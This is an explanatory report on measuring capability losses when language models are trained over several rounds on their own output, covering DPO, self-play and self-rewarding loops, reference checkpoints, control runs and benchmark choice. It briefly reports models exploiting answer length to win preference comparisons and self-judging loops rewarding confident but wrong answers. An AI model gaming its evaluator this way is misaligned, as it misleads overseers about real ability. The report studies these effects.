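# Measuring capability regressions after iterative self-alignment

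## How models are trained on their own output, and what counts as a loss

Iterative self-alignment trains a language model on text that the model has largely written, and often graded, itself. Developers use it to get a model that follows instructions better, or gives answers people like more, without paying people to write and rank every example. In each round, the current model produces new data and the next model learns from it. The next model may lose other abilities in the process, such as recalling facts or doing sums correctly, and a test of helpfulness will not show the loss. Looking for such losses first requires knowing how the training works, because the main methods train the model on different text and can go wrong in different places.

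### From predicting text to answering people

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Pretraining sets these probabilities. The model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and training adjusts its parameters slightly each time to make the correct token more likely. Most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. When given a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories.

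In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into an assistant named InstructGPT. They first used supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so even human preference data is fairly noisy.

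Ouyang and colleagues also pointed out that one can repeat the ranking and reinforcement steps with answers from the latest model. Training in rounds therefore predates self-alignment, which mainly takes people out of the writing and ranking.

### The DPO loss

Self-play and self-rewarding, two of the loops described below, do without a separate reward model. They build on direct preference optimization, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback: a high reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for distance from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model that strikes the best balance gives each answer the probability

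$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $\propto$ means "in proportion to": a rescaling for each prompt makes the probabilities add up to one. Solve this for the reward and it becomes $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now add a common assumption about human choices, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the language model itself:

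$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the better answer to it and $y_l$ is the worse one, all from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that dataset. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same quantity for the reference model, normally the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. Their ratio $\rho(y)$ is above 1 when the model in training gives $y$ a higher probability than the reference model does. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

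At the first step the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and every pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. Training lowers the loss by making the better answer more likely and the worse answer less likely, relative to the reference. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly get more weight, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

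The loss can fail to reflect side effects in two ways. It depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall while the better answer becomes less likely, as long as the worse answer's probability drops faster. It is also computed only on the answers in $\mathcal{D}$, so if no pair there involves chemistry, no term in the loss measures changes in the model's ability in chemistry.

### Three loops

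Throughout this report, M0 is the base model. M1 is the seed model, which enters the first round of training on its own output, usually after supervised fine-tuning on human examples. M2 is the model that comes out of that round, and M3 comes out of the second.

In self-instruct, the model writes the questions as well as the answers. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written by hand. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two by GPT-3 itself, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then produced worked examples for each instruction. For most tasks it wrote an input first, then the output. For classification tasks it wrote the possible labels first, then an input to fit each one, because otherwise most inputs fit the same label (for a task on spotting grammar errors, it mostly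 wrote sentences without any). Filters removed instructions worded too much like existing ones, instructions about images or graphs, and examples that gave one input two different outputs. The rest went into the pool, which grew to about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on them with ordinary supervised learning.

Self-Instruct generates text over many iterations but trains the model on it only once, so it counts as a single round, with M0 as the seed model.

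Self-play fine-tuning needs a set of prompts that already have good answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, took as M1 a model of 7 billion parameters that had already learned from such a set, and had it answer 50,000 of the same prompts afresh. Each prompt now had two answers, the dataset's and M1's, and M2 learned to prefer the dataset's. In the next round M2 supplied fresh losing answers, and M3 learned from those together with the previous round's. To train the successor of model $M_t$, the loss is

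$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{M_t}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{M_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the DPO loss with the two ratios written out. The dataset's answer $y$ is the winner, the previous model's answer $y'$ is the loser, $\lambda$ replaces $\beta$, and the previous model is the reference. The match with DPO holds for the logistic loss function, which Chen and colleagues chose, although they allow others. Nobody compares the two answers, so the dataset's answer counts as the winner even when the model's is better.

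Chen and colleagues prove that the training can't improve the model further once its answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's, so the dataset is both the target and the limit. The dataset's answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models had generated, so the data was less human than the method's description suggests.

Self-rewarding gives up the fixed answers and has the model do the ranking. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, made M1 from Llama 2 70B with two kinds of example. There were 3,200 human-written answers, and 1,630 examples of judging, each a short justification followed by a score out of 5. A judging example got in only if its scores ranked the answers as people had ranked them. After that, a round goes like this:

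1. A model writes new prompts, in the manner of self-instruct.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5. It does so three times, and the average counts.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a pair. If they tie, the prompt drops out.
5. DPO on these pairs turns the current model into the next one.

M1 produced 3,964 pairs for training M2, and M2 produced 6,942 for training M3. The loop also relied on other models. In the main experiments, a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts, and comparisons by Anthropic's Claude 2 were used to decide when to stop training. M1 was trained on both human answers and judging examples, while the paper's "SFT baseline" was trained on the human answers alone.

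The two papers count their rounds differently, and the labels are easy to mix up:

| | Self-play, Chen and colleagues | Self-rewarding, Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 70B |
| M1 | M0 after fine-tuning on UltraChat | M0 after fine-tuning on answers and judging; "Iteration 1" |
| M2 | "iteration 0" | "Iteration 2" |
| M3 | "iteration 1" | "Iteration 3" |

"Iteration 1" is M3 in one paper and M1 in the other. Most of the evidence on self-alignment comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and may not apply to much larger ones.

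### What counts as a loss

A capability regression is a drop, relative to a stated reference checkpoint, in an ability that the training was not meant to reduce. The reference checkpoint is the saved model that a later model is compared with. Intended drops are excluded because some training lowers scores on purpose. For example, a model that has learned to refuse requests for poison recipes will do worse on a test of poison recipes. The checkpoint must be stated because whether a model has regressed can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. M3 may score below M2 but above M0 on the same test.

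Once the checkpoint is settled, a lower score can still have three causes. Suppose a test asks for the capital of Australia, and M1's answer is marked correct but M3's is not. M3 may have lost the fact, so that it can't answer however the question is worded. It may still have the fact but no longer produce it in response to the test's prompt, though it would with different wording or a couple of worked examples. Or it may write "Canberra" in the middle of a friendly paragraph, which the scoring program marks wrong because it accepts only a single letter.

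Ouyang and colleagues give an example that falls between these. They asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that nobody could predict this accurately, discussed speed, distance and the ball's density, and mentioned only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspected that the hedging came from their own instructions, which told contractors to reward humility. A strict grader would fail that reply even though it contains the answer. They also found that GPT-3 could answer questions about code but needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT did. In that case training made an existing ability easier to elicit, and it could presumably also make one harder to elicit.

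The right repair depends on which of the three has happened. Lost knowledge calls for more training or a return to an earlier checkpoint, whereas a different prompt or a better scorer may be enough for the other two. Lost knowledge is also the only one that nobody observes directly. Evaluators infer it after ruling out the prompt and the scorer, and the inference stays provisional because there is always another prompt to try.

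Regressions after alignment training are often called an "alignment tax". Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the tax by running the same tests with and without a long prompt of fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. The prompt made small models worse at writing code and large ones somewhat better. On a word-prediction test it lowered scores slightly for models of every size, though the test's formatting affected scores far more than the prompt did. Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to preference training, reporting that InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on public datasets for reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation. They recovered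 much of the loss, but not all, by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement stage. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) took the same approach to measurement. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the InstructGPT researchers, separates this "performance tax" from the labour and delay that alignment also involves, and notes that the performance tax can be negative. Calling a regression a tax implies that the alignment training caused it, but the measurement shows only a difference between two scores.

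### Why several rounds are different from one

Even one round of training on text a model generated can teach it mistakes. One of the Self-Instruct researchers reviewed 200 of GPT-3's examples by hand and found that 58% had a correct and acceptable output. None of the filters had checked for correctness. But GPT-3's weights did not change while it generated the examples, so its mistakes entered the training data only once. Over several rounds, M2 is trained on M1's mistakes and then generates the training data for M3.

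The effect of a model's wrong answers on later models depends on the training method. In supervised training on a model's own answers, as in self-instruct, the model learns to repeat the wrong ones. In self-play, the model's own answers are always the rejected ones, so training makes its errors less likely. But if M1 answered correctly in different words from the preferred answer, training makes that correct answer less likely too. In self-rewarding, a wrong answer can be scored as the winner, and training then reinforces it. Yuan and colleagues' scoring prompt awards its five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and none explicitly requires the answer to be true. If M1 scores confident prose too highly, M2 learns to write it, and M2 then scores the answers used to train M3.

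*GRAM-R²* (2025) describes the spread of errors from noisy labels as a main challenge in training reward models on their own labels. It reports that these errors can degrade a model over successive rounds, and it filters out doubtful labels and weak explanations to contain them. Reward models only score text, so this does not show that a chat model loses knowledge in the same way.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for optimism by proving that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. It analyses a simplified loop in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model itself gives it, and a model fails when it gives its own favourite answer a probability of one half or less. Neither definition depends on whether the answer is correct. With this reward, $\beta=1$ and the current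 model as reference, the closed form given earlier for the best model squares the probabilities and rescales them every round. A model that starts at 60% for one answer and 40% for another goes to 69% and 31% after one round, then to 84% and 16% after two. The theorem treats this change the same way whether the favourite was right, in which case the model has improved, or wrong, in which case it is now much surer of a mistake.

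Even with flawless data, models can drift over several rounds of self-play because the penalty ties each new model only to its immediate predecessor. M3 can therefore end up further from M1 than the penalty in either round would suggest.

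## Choosing the checkpoint to compare with

Yuan and colleagues published benchmark scores for every model in the chain from their self-rewarding experiment, and these scores show how much a finding of regression can depend on the reference checkpoint.

### The self-rewarding run

In this run, M1 was the fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, and M2 and M3 came from two rounds of self-rewarding. The ability that the training was meant to improve did improve. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. It preferred M1's answers 9.94% of the time, M2's 15.38% and M3's 20.44%. Head to head on 256 other prompts, M3 beat M2 on 47.7%, lost on 12.5% and tied on the rest. Average answer length also more than doubled from M1 to M3, which Yuan and colleagues say may partly explain the higher win rates.

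They then ran nine standard benchmarks that had little to do with the training prompts. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Subject | Base (M0) | SFT baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | school science | 80.20 | 76.49 | 78.14 | 74.84 | 72.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 57.40 | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| HellaSwag | what happens next | 85.30 | 85.17 | 84.99 | 84.27 | 83.29 |
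| SIQA | social situations | 50.70 | 51.48 | 53.02 | 51.23 | 49.28 |
| PIQA | everyday physics | 82.80 | 82.59 | 82.92 | 81.94 | 80.79 |
| GSM8K | maths word problems | 56.80 | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| MMLU | exams in many subjects | 68.90 | 69.76 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |
| OBQA | elementary science facts | 60.20 | 57.80 | 57.60 | 57.60 | 58.40 |
| NQ | factual questions | 25.30 | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

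### Two readings of one table

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models "did not lose ability on NLP Benchmarks". They compare the models with the base model and the SFT baseline, and call the scores roughly similar. That description is fair on average: M3's mean over the nine tests is 61.8, against 63.1 for the base model and 62.7 for the SFT baseline. M3 scores higher than the base model on GSM8K, MMLU and NQ. They also say that some drop would be unsurprising, since the training prompts drew on other skills, and they mention the alignment tax seen with InstructGPT.

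The results look worse when the table is read round by round. Seven of the nine scores fall from M1 to M2 and again from M2 to M3. Over the two rounds, ARC-Easy loses 5.8 points, ARC-Challenge 4.4, SIQA 3.7, NQ 3.6 and GSM8K 2.6. MMLU stays between 69.3 and 69.4, and OBQA rises by 0.8. M1's mean is 64.4, which is 2.6 points above M3's and about twice the gap between M3 and the base model.

On GSM8K, whether M3 shows a gain or a regression depends on the checkpoint it is compared with. M3 scores 0.9 points above the base model, 7.0 above the SFT baseline and 2.6 below M1. M1 was already 9.6 points above the SFT baseline before any preference training, and the two rounds that followed reduced that lead. M1 and the SFT baseline were both fine-tuned from the base model, but only M1 was trained on the judging examples, and M3 was then trained from M1. Perhaps writing justifications for scores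 gave M1 useful practice in reasoning, though nobody tested this.

The claim that the models "did not lose ability" is therefore too strong for the self-made rounds, which are the paper's subject. It is a reasonable summary of the overall change from the base model to M3, except on ARC-Easy, where M3 scores 7.9 points below the base model. The round-by-round comparison is also uncertain, because some of the smaller drops may be chance and Yuan and colleagues warn that their scoring of several multiple-choice tests may not reflect the models' true ability.

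### What each reference can answer

No single reference is the right one for every purpose. For M3, the main options come out as follows:

| Reference | Question it answers | Tests on which M3 is lower | Change in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (M0) | Has the knowledge from pretraining survived? | 6 of 9 | −1.3 |
| SFT baseline | Is the result better than training on the human answers alone? | 7 of 9 | −0.9 |
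| Seed model (M1) | What did the self-made rounds do? | 7 of 9 | −2.6 |
| Previous round (M2) | Was the last round worth running? | 7 of 9 | −1.1 |

The base model is the natural reference for measuring loss of pretraining knowledge, but a later model can score higher without knowing more, because base models are poor at answering questions. On NQ, for example, M3 scores 6.6 points above the base model. The base model's scores in the table match those in Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) on all nine tests, so Yuan and colleagues presumably copied them. The NQ score, 25.3, is the one *Llama 2* reports for a prompt with no worked examples. The score rises to 33.0 with one example, 39.5 with five and 44.3 with 64. A single example therefore adds 7.7 points without any training, which is more than M3's advantage, so M3 may know no more facts than the base model and could know fewer.

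Copying a reference score from another paper is also risky because scores depend on the test set-up. *GPT-Fathom* (2023), an independent benchmark study, tested the same Llama 2 70B base model as Meta in its own set-up. With one worked example per prompt, it reports 79.6 on ARC-Challenge, where Meta reported 57.4, and 68.4 on HellaSwag, where Meta reported 85.3. Both gaps are more than twice as large as any drop in the self-rewarding table, and training can't explain them because the model was the same. An evaluator should therefore rerun the reference checkpoint with the same prompts and scoring code as the later model.

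Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, dealt with the first problem by showing base models a few worked examples, only to teach them the answer format. Even so, they concluded that much of the gain after training came from better instruction following. They therefore also studied models that already followed instructions before the reasoning training began. When that training used only small datasets, gains and losses were both small, whereas the gains over base models had been large, especially in maths and logic. The amounts of data also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference checkpoint, but the difference is in the same direction as the NQ result.

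The seed model is the best default for measuring regressions from self-alignment, because all later changes come from training on self-generated data. Its training data needs checking, though. The SFT baseline wrote the judging examples used to train M1, so M1 had already learned from some machine-written text. Anyone who counts that step as self-alignment would start from the SFT baseline instead. Yuan and colleagues trained models this way, but the baseline was a poor judge. It gave most responses 4 out of 5, so the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs. They compared these models on win rates, which don't measure benchmark performance.

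In some methods the base model and the seed model are the same. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 models write solutions to maths and coding problems, and an automatic check kept the correct ones. Each round fine-tuned the base model afresh on the newest solutions, so comparing with the base model also measures the effect of the self-made data. On Big-Bench Hard, a suite of 23 difficult tasks that the training had not targeted, the researchers found no major degradation. The model trained on maths did better than the base model with prompts that included worked reasoning, and about as well with prompts for a direct answer.

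Comparing each checkpoint with the one from the previous round helps to decide when to stop. The coding runs in *Beyond Human Data* made most of their gains in the first round. Further rounds kept raising scores on the training problems but lowered them on held-out problems from the same dataset and on HumanEval, a separate coding test. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports a similar peak for ordinary iterative DPO, whose win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7 after the second round to 23.4 after the third. The choice is easy there because even the trained goal got worse. It is harder in the self-rewarding run, where M3 gained five points of win rate over M2 but its mean benchmark score fell by 1.1. Yuan and colleagues' stopping rule could not detect that drop because it used no benchmark scores. Every 200 training steps, they had Claude 2 compare the latest answers with those from the previous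 saved checkpoint on 253 prompts.

Comparing each model only with the previous round's can also miss a slow decline. The HellaSwag score fell by 0.7 points in one round and 1.0 in the next. A developer who tolerated a drop of one point per round would have accepted both models, and could keep accepting new ones indefinitely as the score fell. Keeping the seed model as a second, fixed reference prevents this.

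### Control runs

Even a comparison with the right checkpoint doesn't show which part of the training caused a regression, because several things differed at once between M1 and M3. The model trained for longer, under a different loss, on chat-style prompts, with answers it had written and ranked itself. A control run repeats the training with one of these changed, so a difference in the result has fewer possible explanations.

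**Further training on human data.** The control for M3 would start from M1 and use the same loss and the same number of pairs, but with answers written and ranked by people. If the ARC-Easy score still fell by 5.8 points, the self-made data would not be the cause. *Beyond Human Data* includes a careful comparison of this type, though with supervised training. The researchers fine-tuned one model on human solutions to about 5,000 maths questions, and another on correct solutions to the same questions that the model itself had written. The self-written solutions led to a better score on the maths test. This is evidence about the trained skill, but not about other skills. The self-play paper has a related control that trains for extra epochs on its original dataset.

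In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) did measure other skills. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task and recorded the average drop on the other tasks, always against the initial model. Their outside data came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of people. Training Llama 3.1 8B on this data for MMLU raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points and lowered its scores on the other tasks by 38.5 points on average. Training on answers that the initial model had generated once also caused severe losses. But when two Qwen models generated new answers at the start of each round, they lost little or nothing on the other tasks and reached about the same accuracy on the trained task as with the larger model's data.

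So more rounds need not mean more damage, and fresh self-written data may even protect other abilities. However, the loop kept only answers that a checker had marked correct, a safeguard that self-rewarding lacks. The same experiments also show that matching the number of training steps is not enough. With a lower learning rate, the models forgot less but learned the task less well, even with more epochs. A control that learns less tends to look safer, so the fair comparison is between losses in other abilities at a similar gain on the trained task.

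**One round on the same amount of data.** M3's training used 10,906 preference pairs over two rounds. To test whether the repetition matters, M1 could generate all 10,906 pairs and be trained on them in a single round. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) ran this control on GSM8K with Llama 2-Chat 70B, pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones. Accuracy was 73.1% after one round, 74.8% after one round with twice as many pairs, and 78.0% after two rounds. Most of the second round's benefit therefore came from updating the model before it generated more data. In *Beyond Human Data*, one round with three times the usual number of solutions reached 40.3% on the maths test, against 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Those gaps are small, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat their runs and measure the variation.

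*AIPO* (2024) split a fixed amount of data over different numbers of rounds. More and smaller rounds gave better and steadier results, but iterating also made the model exploit length more, winning comparisons by writing longer answers. All three experiments show that using more rounds improves performance on the trained goal. None of them shows whether two rounds harm other capabilities more than one large round would, which is what a regression study needs to establish.

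**The same loop with an outside judge.** The model still writes the answers, but a separate model ranks them. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compared this with self-judging, using Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of about 7 billion parameters. Models this small judge poorly when asked for a score, so in the self-judging runs the reward was how much more probable the current model made an answer than the base model did. In the other runs, the reward model InternLM2 ranked the answers. The table gives the mean score on five tests: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OBQA, SIQA and GSM8K.

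| Model and judge | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, judging itself | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama 2, outside judge | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |
| Llama 3, judging itself | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3, outside judge | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

Llama 2 lost 9 points in two rounds when it judged its own answers, and gained 10 when an outside judge did so. Bad ranking looks like the main cause of the loss, since the model wrote its own answers in both cases. But the outside judge also used the tests' answer labels, and most of the prompts came from the training portions of the same five tests. Part of the 10-point gain therefore came from training on test-like questions with known answers, and the experiment doesn't show how well an outside judge would have done without the labels.

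Self-judging did Llama 3 hardly any harm. Its M3 is slightly worse than M2 but slightly better than M1, so here too, whether the model regressed depends on which checkpoint it is compared with. Its GSM8K score is more useful. With the outside judge, it rose from 78.39 to 80.82 and then fell to 76.04, below where it started. Self-judging can't explain that fall, because the model did no judging in that run.

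### What a missing control leaves undecided

Yuan and colleagues report none of these three controls for their nine benchmarks. Their table is good evidence that scores fell over the two rounds of training on self-made data, but weak evidence about why. The 5.8-point drop on ARC-Easy could result from preference training on chat prompts, whoever writes and ranks the answers. In that case human data would have lowered the score as much, and replacing the judge would not help. The drop could also come from M1's faulty rankings, which an outside judge might correct, as one seems to have done for the small Llama 2 model. Or it may depend on the size of the dataset rather than the number of rounds, so that one large round would have done the same harm. Someone deciding whether to use the method needs to know which explanation is true, because each would require a different change to the training.

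## Choosing the tests

A control run can explain a drop in capability only if some test has shown one. Researchers on self-alignment mostly took their tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built the leaderboard to compare different models, and some of its tests are poor at measuring what one model has lost since its last round of training.

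### The first leaderboard

The leaderboard opened in summer 2023, according to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, and used six tests:

| Test | What a question looks like | Questions | Worked examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science: which warms your hands fastest when you rub them, dry palms or palms covered in water, oil or lotion? | 1,172 | 25 | Accuracy, adjusted for answer length |
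| HellaSwag | The start of an everyday scene, with four possible endings | 10,042 | 10 | Accuracy, adjusted for answer length |
| MMLU | A four-option exam question in one of 57 subjects, from elementary maths to law | 14,042 | 5 | Accuracy |
| TruthfulQA | A question that invites a popular falsehood, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds | 817 | 0 | Share of probability on true answers |
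| Winogrande | A gap with two candidates: the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the … is too big | 1,267 | 5 | Accuracy |
| GSM8K | A school maths problem in words that takes several steps | 1,319 | 5 | Accuracy of the final number |

Worked examples are solved questions that come before the real one in the prompt. The zero for TruthfulQA is misleading, since the scoring software puts six question-and-answer pairs in front of every question. Only GSM8K requires the model to write an answer. On the other five tests, the software compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers.

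Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* explains that its staff found published scores nearly impossible to reproduce, because papers gave no code or used prompts that favored their own model. They decided to run every model on the same questions in the same order. More than two million people visited the leaderboard over ten months. Its six tests were cheap for a small research team to run, needed no human or GPT-4 judge, and came with scores for rival models. In their self-play paper, Chen and colleagues call the leaderboard "widely used" and adopt its software and settings unchanged. Yuan and colleagues include four of the six tests among the nine they use for self-rewarding.

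### The second leaderboard

In June 2024 Hugging Face archived this version and started another with six new tests. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons: the best models had reached human level on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, some models had probably trained on test questions, and MMLU contained errors. The settings below come from Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*, and the last column follows from the number of answer options.

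| Test | What a question looks like | Worked examples | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | A request with conditions that a program can check, such as including a given keyword | 0 | About 0% |
| BBH | One of 23 varied tasks, such as spotting sarcasm or evaluating a true-or-false expression | 3 | Depends on the task |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems from a set of high-school competitions | 4 | About 0% |
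| GPQA | PhD-level biology, physics or chemistry, with four options | 0 | 25% |
| MuSR | A text of about 1,000 words, such as a murder mystery to solve | 0 | About 34% on average |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU with ten options | 5 | 10% |

The second leaderboard did not last long either. On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw described it in a Hugging Face post as "completed, retired, dead". Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it among archived projects, with over 11,000 models evaluated since 2023. Anyone can still run the tests, which remain useful for comparing two checkpoints of an open model.

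### How far a score can fall

On a multiple-choice test, a model gets some answers right by luck. Suppose that it knows a share $a$ of the answers and guesses the rest among $k$ options. Its expected score $s$, and the share it knows, are then

$$s=a+\frac{1-a}{k},\qquad a=\frac{s-1/k}{1-1/k}.$$

The formula shows only roughly how much a test can detect, because a real model's answers don't divide neatly into known ones and guesses. Hugging Face rescaled the multiple-choice scores on the second leaderboard in the same way, so that guessing scored zero.

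In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran self-play fine-tuning from the same 7-billion-parameter seed model that Chen and colleagues used. They trained for five rounds, up to M6, and used ten tests from the two leaderboards. M1 scored 28.9% on GPQA, so by the formula it knew about 5% of the answers, and losing all of them would have lowered its score by only 3.9 points. M1 also started at 1.75% on MATH and at 38.9% on MuSR, where guessing gives about 34%. Three of the six newer tests could therefore detect almost no regression. MMLU was much more informative: the score fell from 56.9% to 53.6%, which by the formula means the share of answers known fell from 43% to 38%.

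The same test can work well for a stronger model, whose score has room to fall. On Hugging Face's rescaled GPQA, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 19.67 and the instruction-tuned version scored 4.92. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive fine-tuning had damaged expert knowledge, but the answer format could also have caused the drop.

The number of answer options also affects sensitivity. If a model no longer knows the answers to 10% of the questions and has to guess, its score falls by 10 points on GSM8K, 7.5 on a four-option test and 5 on Winogrande, which has two options. Winogrande is therefore the least sensitive of the first six tests, excluding TruthfulQA, which has no fixed guessing level.

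A test on which the model scores near the ceiling can miss a regression because the questions are too easy. If training cuts the probability of the right answer from 95% to 70%, the model still chooses it, and accuracy stays the same. Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. The highest scores in Hugging Face's archive are 92.8 on HellaSwag and 89.4 on MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models now exceed 90% on MMLU, which limits what the test can measure.

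For a 7-billion-parameter model, only HellaSwag comes close to this problem, where Chen and colleagues' seed model already scored 82.9%. MMLU and GSM8K are no longer useful for ranking the best models, but they still suit a small model better than MATH Level 5 or GPQA from the newer suite.

### Rewarded style and leaked questions

Alignment training can raise some scores through the style it teaches. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question is how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The dataset's answer opens with a disclaimer that it has no current data, then names buses. M2 gave exact percentages that were probably made up, while M3 opened with a disclaimer like the dataset's. M3's answer is more honest, and such caution tends to raise TruthfulQA scores. In that run, TruthfulQA rose from 43.7 to 55.2 between M1 and M3, while MMLU fell from 60.9 to 59.3. A model's answers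 can become more cautious while its knowledge declines slightly, so a gain on TruthfulQA can't offset a loss on MMLU.

IFEval has the same weakness, and it is worse there because the training aims to improve instruction following. Hugging Face warns that the format favours chat models. In Wang and colleagues' rerun of self-play, IFEval rose from 2.8% for M1 to 22.9% for M6, and the mean of all ten tests rose from 38.6 to 40.6. Without IFEval, the mean rose only from 42.5 to 42.6, because a gain of 9.7 points on GSM8K roughly cancelled drops on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH and MuSR. IFEval is worth running, but its score should be reported separately from those for knowledge and reasoning.

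Leaked test questions distort the comparison differently. Hugging Face found that some instruction-tuning datasets included questions from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Its staff acknowledged on the leaderboard's forum that contamination was a problem there, and that it is hard to know what a model has trained on. For a regression study, the timing of the leak decides what happens:

- If a leaked question enters the training data between M1 and M3, M3 can memorise the answer, and the higher score hides any loss of ability.
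- If M1 had already memorised the answer, later training may erase it. The score falls although the model reasons as well as before.

If a leak affects both checkpoints equally, its effect partly cancels out, so comparisons within one chain of models are somewhat safer than comparisons between unrelated models. It doesn't cancel completely, since M1 may answer a leaked question from memory while M3 may have to work it out. Evaluators can look for test questions in the training text, including the text the model wrote itself, because a model can reproduce questions it saw in pretraining. They can also write new questions or change the names and numbers in old ones. A drop on the original GSM8K but not on fresh problems of the same difficulty would point to lost memorisation.

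### What both suites leave out

Neither leaderboard directly tests recall of rare facts, and neither asks a model to write code or hold a conversation of several turns. Their questions are in English, and even MuSR's texts are only about 1,000 words long. The leaderboards also don't measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The lack of multi-turn conversations matters for self-play, because Chen and colleagues trained on only the first exchange of each UltraChat dialogue. They did add MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades.

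In *CapTrack* (2026), Thede, Winzeck and colleagues set out to fill most of these gaps. They combined 28 existing benchmarks and sorted the abilities into three groups:

| Group | Abilities | Some of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| CAN: what the model can do with an ideal prompt | Knowledge and skills; reasoning; understanding a given text; staying faithful to facts and sources; coping with rewording, new domains and other languages | PopQA, GSM8K, HumanEval, HotpotQA, MGSM |
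| WILL: what it does by default | Willingness to answer; how much relevant information it gives; style and length | HarmBench, ELI5, first turn of MT-Bench |
| HOW: how it carries out a request | Following instructions; output format; using tools; keeping track over several turns; long inputs; citing sources | IFEval, BFCL, second turn of MT-Bench, RULER |

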